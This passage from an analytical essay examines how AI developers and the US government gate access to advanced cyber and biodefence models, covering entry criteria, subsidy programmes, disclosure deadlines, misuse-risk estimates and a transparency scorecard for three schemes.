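The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the technique. Excluded specialists would not learn the technique any sooner, but they could count the published codes and see how long each technique had been kept secret. A company could still hide a technique by never publishing a code for it, so an auditor would have to check for omissions.

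A gatekeeper can also make openness a condition of free access. OpenAI requires applicants to its biodefence programme to explain how they will make their results available, and gives priority to those with a clear plan, according to its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. This may deter companies with commercial secrets from applying.

Newcomers need a way to get access that does not depend on past achievements. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who got approval from Anthropic within three hours of being blocked, and suggests that the company looks for public work such as published analyses, conference talks and flaws the applicant is credited with finding. A newcomer tier could instead require an identity check and a skills test taken without AI, and limit use of the model to practice systems. The gatekeeper would have to pay for the tests.

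Supervised training places would give beginners experience they can't get from reading. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, an American centre that helps state and local bodies share information about cyber threats. It combines Daybreak access with training and practical help for public-sector and water-system defenders. The pilot helps people who already work for such bodies, but not beginners without an employer. A gatekeeper could reach more beginners by asking each large approved organisation to reserve a few places for trainees, though supervising them would take up experienced staff's time.

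Independent evaluators with access to a model, such as SecureBio with GPT‑6.2 Astra, can check its developer's claims. Each evaluator becomes another target for thieves, so it needs the same security as an approved user. It also needs a guaranteed date for receiving each model. Otherwise a government or developer can withdraw access without notice, as AISI found with Claude Mythos 5.1.

### What the subsidies pay for

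These rules don't help a defender who gets approval but can't afford the model. Anthropic and OpenAI announced several subsidies in 2026, most of them credits for using their own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the largest. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* covers a smaller one for local governments.

| Subsidy | Value | Who can use it | What they get |
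|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers | Use of Claude to patch flaws, automate repairs and make software resistant to whole classes of attack |
| Anthropic, local government programme | $15 million | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Public models only, with weekly training |
| OpenAI, earlier cyber credits | $10 million | First went to four specialist security firms | Use of OpenAI's models |
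| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Utilities, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, starting in the US | Subsidised access, training and technical support |
| OpenAI, government discount | Half price | Verified government bodies | Daybreak Blue; Daybreak Red costs the full price |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | No total stated | Academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and small or mid-sized company teams worldwide | Free use of GPT‑Rosalind |

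The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. It may therefore cost the company much less than $1 billion if its prices are well above its computing costs. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credit within six months. After that, a utility that relies on Daybreak for repairs may have to pay full price or switch suppliers.

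At Anthropic's current prices, the daily code scans in the earlier example would cost one organisation about $219,000 over six months, so $1 billion would pay for roughly 4,600 organisations. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Most buy software instead of writing it, so they would need fewer scans, but they would also need staff to act on the results.

Credits do not pay those staff or the overloaded maintainers of open-source projects. Anthropic has set aside part of its $35 million fund for patching, which could help if the model produces repairs that maintainers can accept quickly. The company's earlier $4 million in direct donations could pay people. Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants, so many projects will have to wait.

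OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying for a subsidy guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. But OpenAI promises to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue. The freelance researcher from the earlier example fits none of the listed groups unless she maintains open-source software.

In biology, American university laboratories can apply through their lead researcher, and academic teams anywhere can ask for free use of GPT‑Rosalind under Rosalind Biodefense. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists partners including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and CEPI, an international vaccine coalition. These are large institutions, so they don't show how a small university laboratory would fare. OpenAI says it receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback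 on rejected ones, but applicants can revise and resubmit them.

### Where the rules conflict

Publishing the entry criteria helps honest applicants send the right documents the first time, but it also helps impostors prepare better forgeries. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The check described earlier received 100,000 applications, 50 of them malicious. It refused 5% of legitimate applicants and admitted 10% of malicious ones. If publication cut the refusal rate for legitimate applicants to 2% but raised the admission rate for malicious ones to 20%, the gatekeeper would admit about 3,000 more legitimate applicants and five more attackers, or about 600 more legitimate applicants for each additional attacker.

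If each wrongful refusal costs society $10,000, publication is worthwhile as long as an additional attacker does less than about $6 million of harm. The harm may be below that limit in a tier for malware analysis, but probably not in one for attacking power grids. In either tier, the gatekeeper can publish what applicants must prove and keep its methods for detecting forgeries secret.

Fast disclosure has a similar problem. Suppose approved users report 1,000 flaws and software makers repair half of the remaining flaws every 30 days. A 30-day deadline would expose 500 unrepaired flaws, and a 90-day deadline would expose 125. Even if the shorter deadline doubled the speed of repairs, it would still expose 250.

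The case for the shorter deadline is that attackers may find the flaws anyway. Users who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature instead of remaining exposed until a patch arrives. But a fixed deadline is much harder to meet for a volunteer project with hundreds of reports than for a large company.

A gatekeeper could initially allow 30 days and extend that for a maintainer who is working on a repair, unless attackers are already using the flaw. Approved users can also shorten the repair by sending a patch with each report. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI did this for 304 critical findings made with GPT‑6 Cyber.

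Wider training raises the chance of misuse, but the proportional increase depends on the tier. The earlier example assumed that one approved user in 10,000 becomes dangerous each year. If the rate for trainees is ten times higher, admitting 2,000 of them would add two dangerous accounts a year. The expected number would rise from 9.5 to 11.5 in a lower tier with 95,000 users, and from 0.2 to 2.2 in a top tier with 2,000.

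Training should therefore start in the lower tier, where the added risk is small compared with the existing risk. Trainees might never learn to handle the strongest tools there, so an approved firm could let them watch its work on the top tier and check the model's reports without giving them an account.

### The scorecard

Outsiders can judge a scheme by six statistics, but some are easy to misread. A median waiting time that covers only completed applications leaves out applicants who are still waiting. If 60 applicants get an answer in two days and another 40 have heard nothing after six weeks, the median for completed applications is two days. The gatekeeper should also publish how many applicants are still waiting and how long they have waited.

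A low share of successful appeals could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeal panel upholds whatever the gatekeeper decides. The number of appeals and the panel's reasons would help distinguish the two. The share of individuals and small organisations among those admitted is meaningful only when compared with their share of applications.

The table applies the scorecard to the three schemes as they stood in early December 2026.

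| Item | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | White House trusted partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of legitimate applicants refused | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Median waiting time | No median; targets of two days (Defense) and two weeks (Red Team) | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Share of small organisations and individuals admitted | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
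| Share of appeals upheld | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Time from finding to publication | No overall figure; deadline for serious flaws falls from 90 to 30 days in January 2027 | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Date of the restriction's next review | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |

None of the 18 entries contains a measured result. Anthropic does best because it has published two targets, though these don't show how long anyone actually waited. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* gave a target of two business days for a decision, which rose to seven in October.

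OpenAI has made a start by reporting that its programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. Without a breakdown by size or the number of applications, this total does not show whether small organisations have a fair chance of approval. OpenAI will remove GPT‑5.5‑Cyber from its programming interface on 1 February 2027, but this retires an old model and does not commit the company to reviewing who may use the newer ones.

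The White House list is the hardest to judge because the June order sets no criteria for joining it, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote in August that the country still lacked a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of advanced models, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The compliance reviews due in January under the September accord do not cover the list.

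Gatekeepers could fill in much of the table from their own records, which show when each application arrived, when they answered it and whether it came from an individual. Setting a review date requires only a decision. The share of legitimate applicants refused is harder to measure because gatekeepers would need an audit. To measure publication times, they would need reports from approved users, who make most of the findings.

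The most important items differ by tier. In a tier for everyday defence, wrongful refusals and long waits affect the most people, so an outsider should ask for figures on these first. A top tier has few applicants but gives its members the greatest advantage, so appeals and the next review date matter more there.
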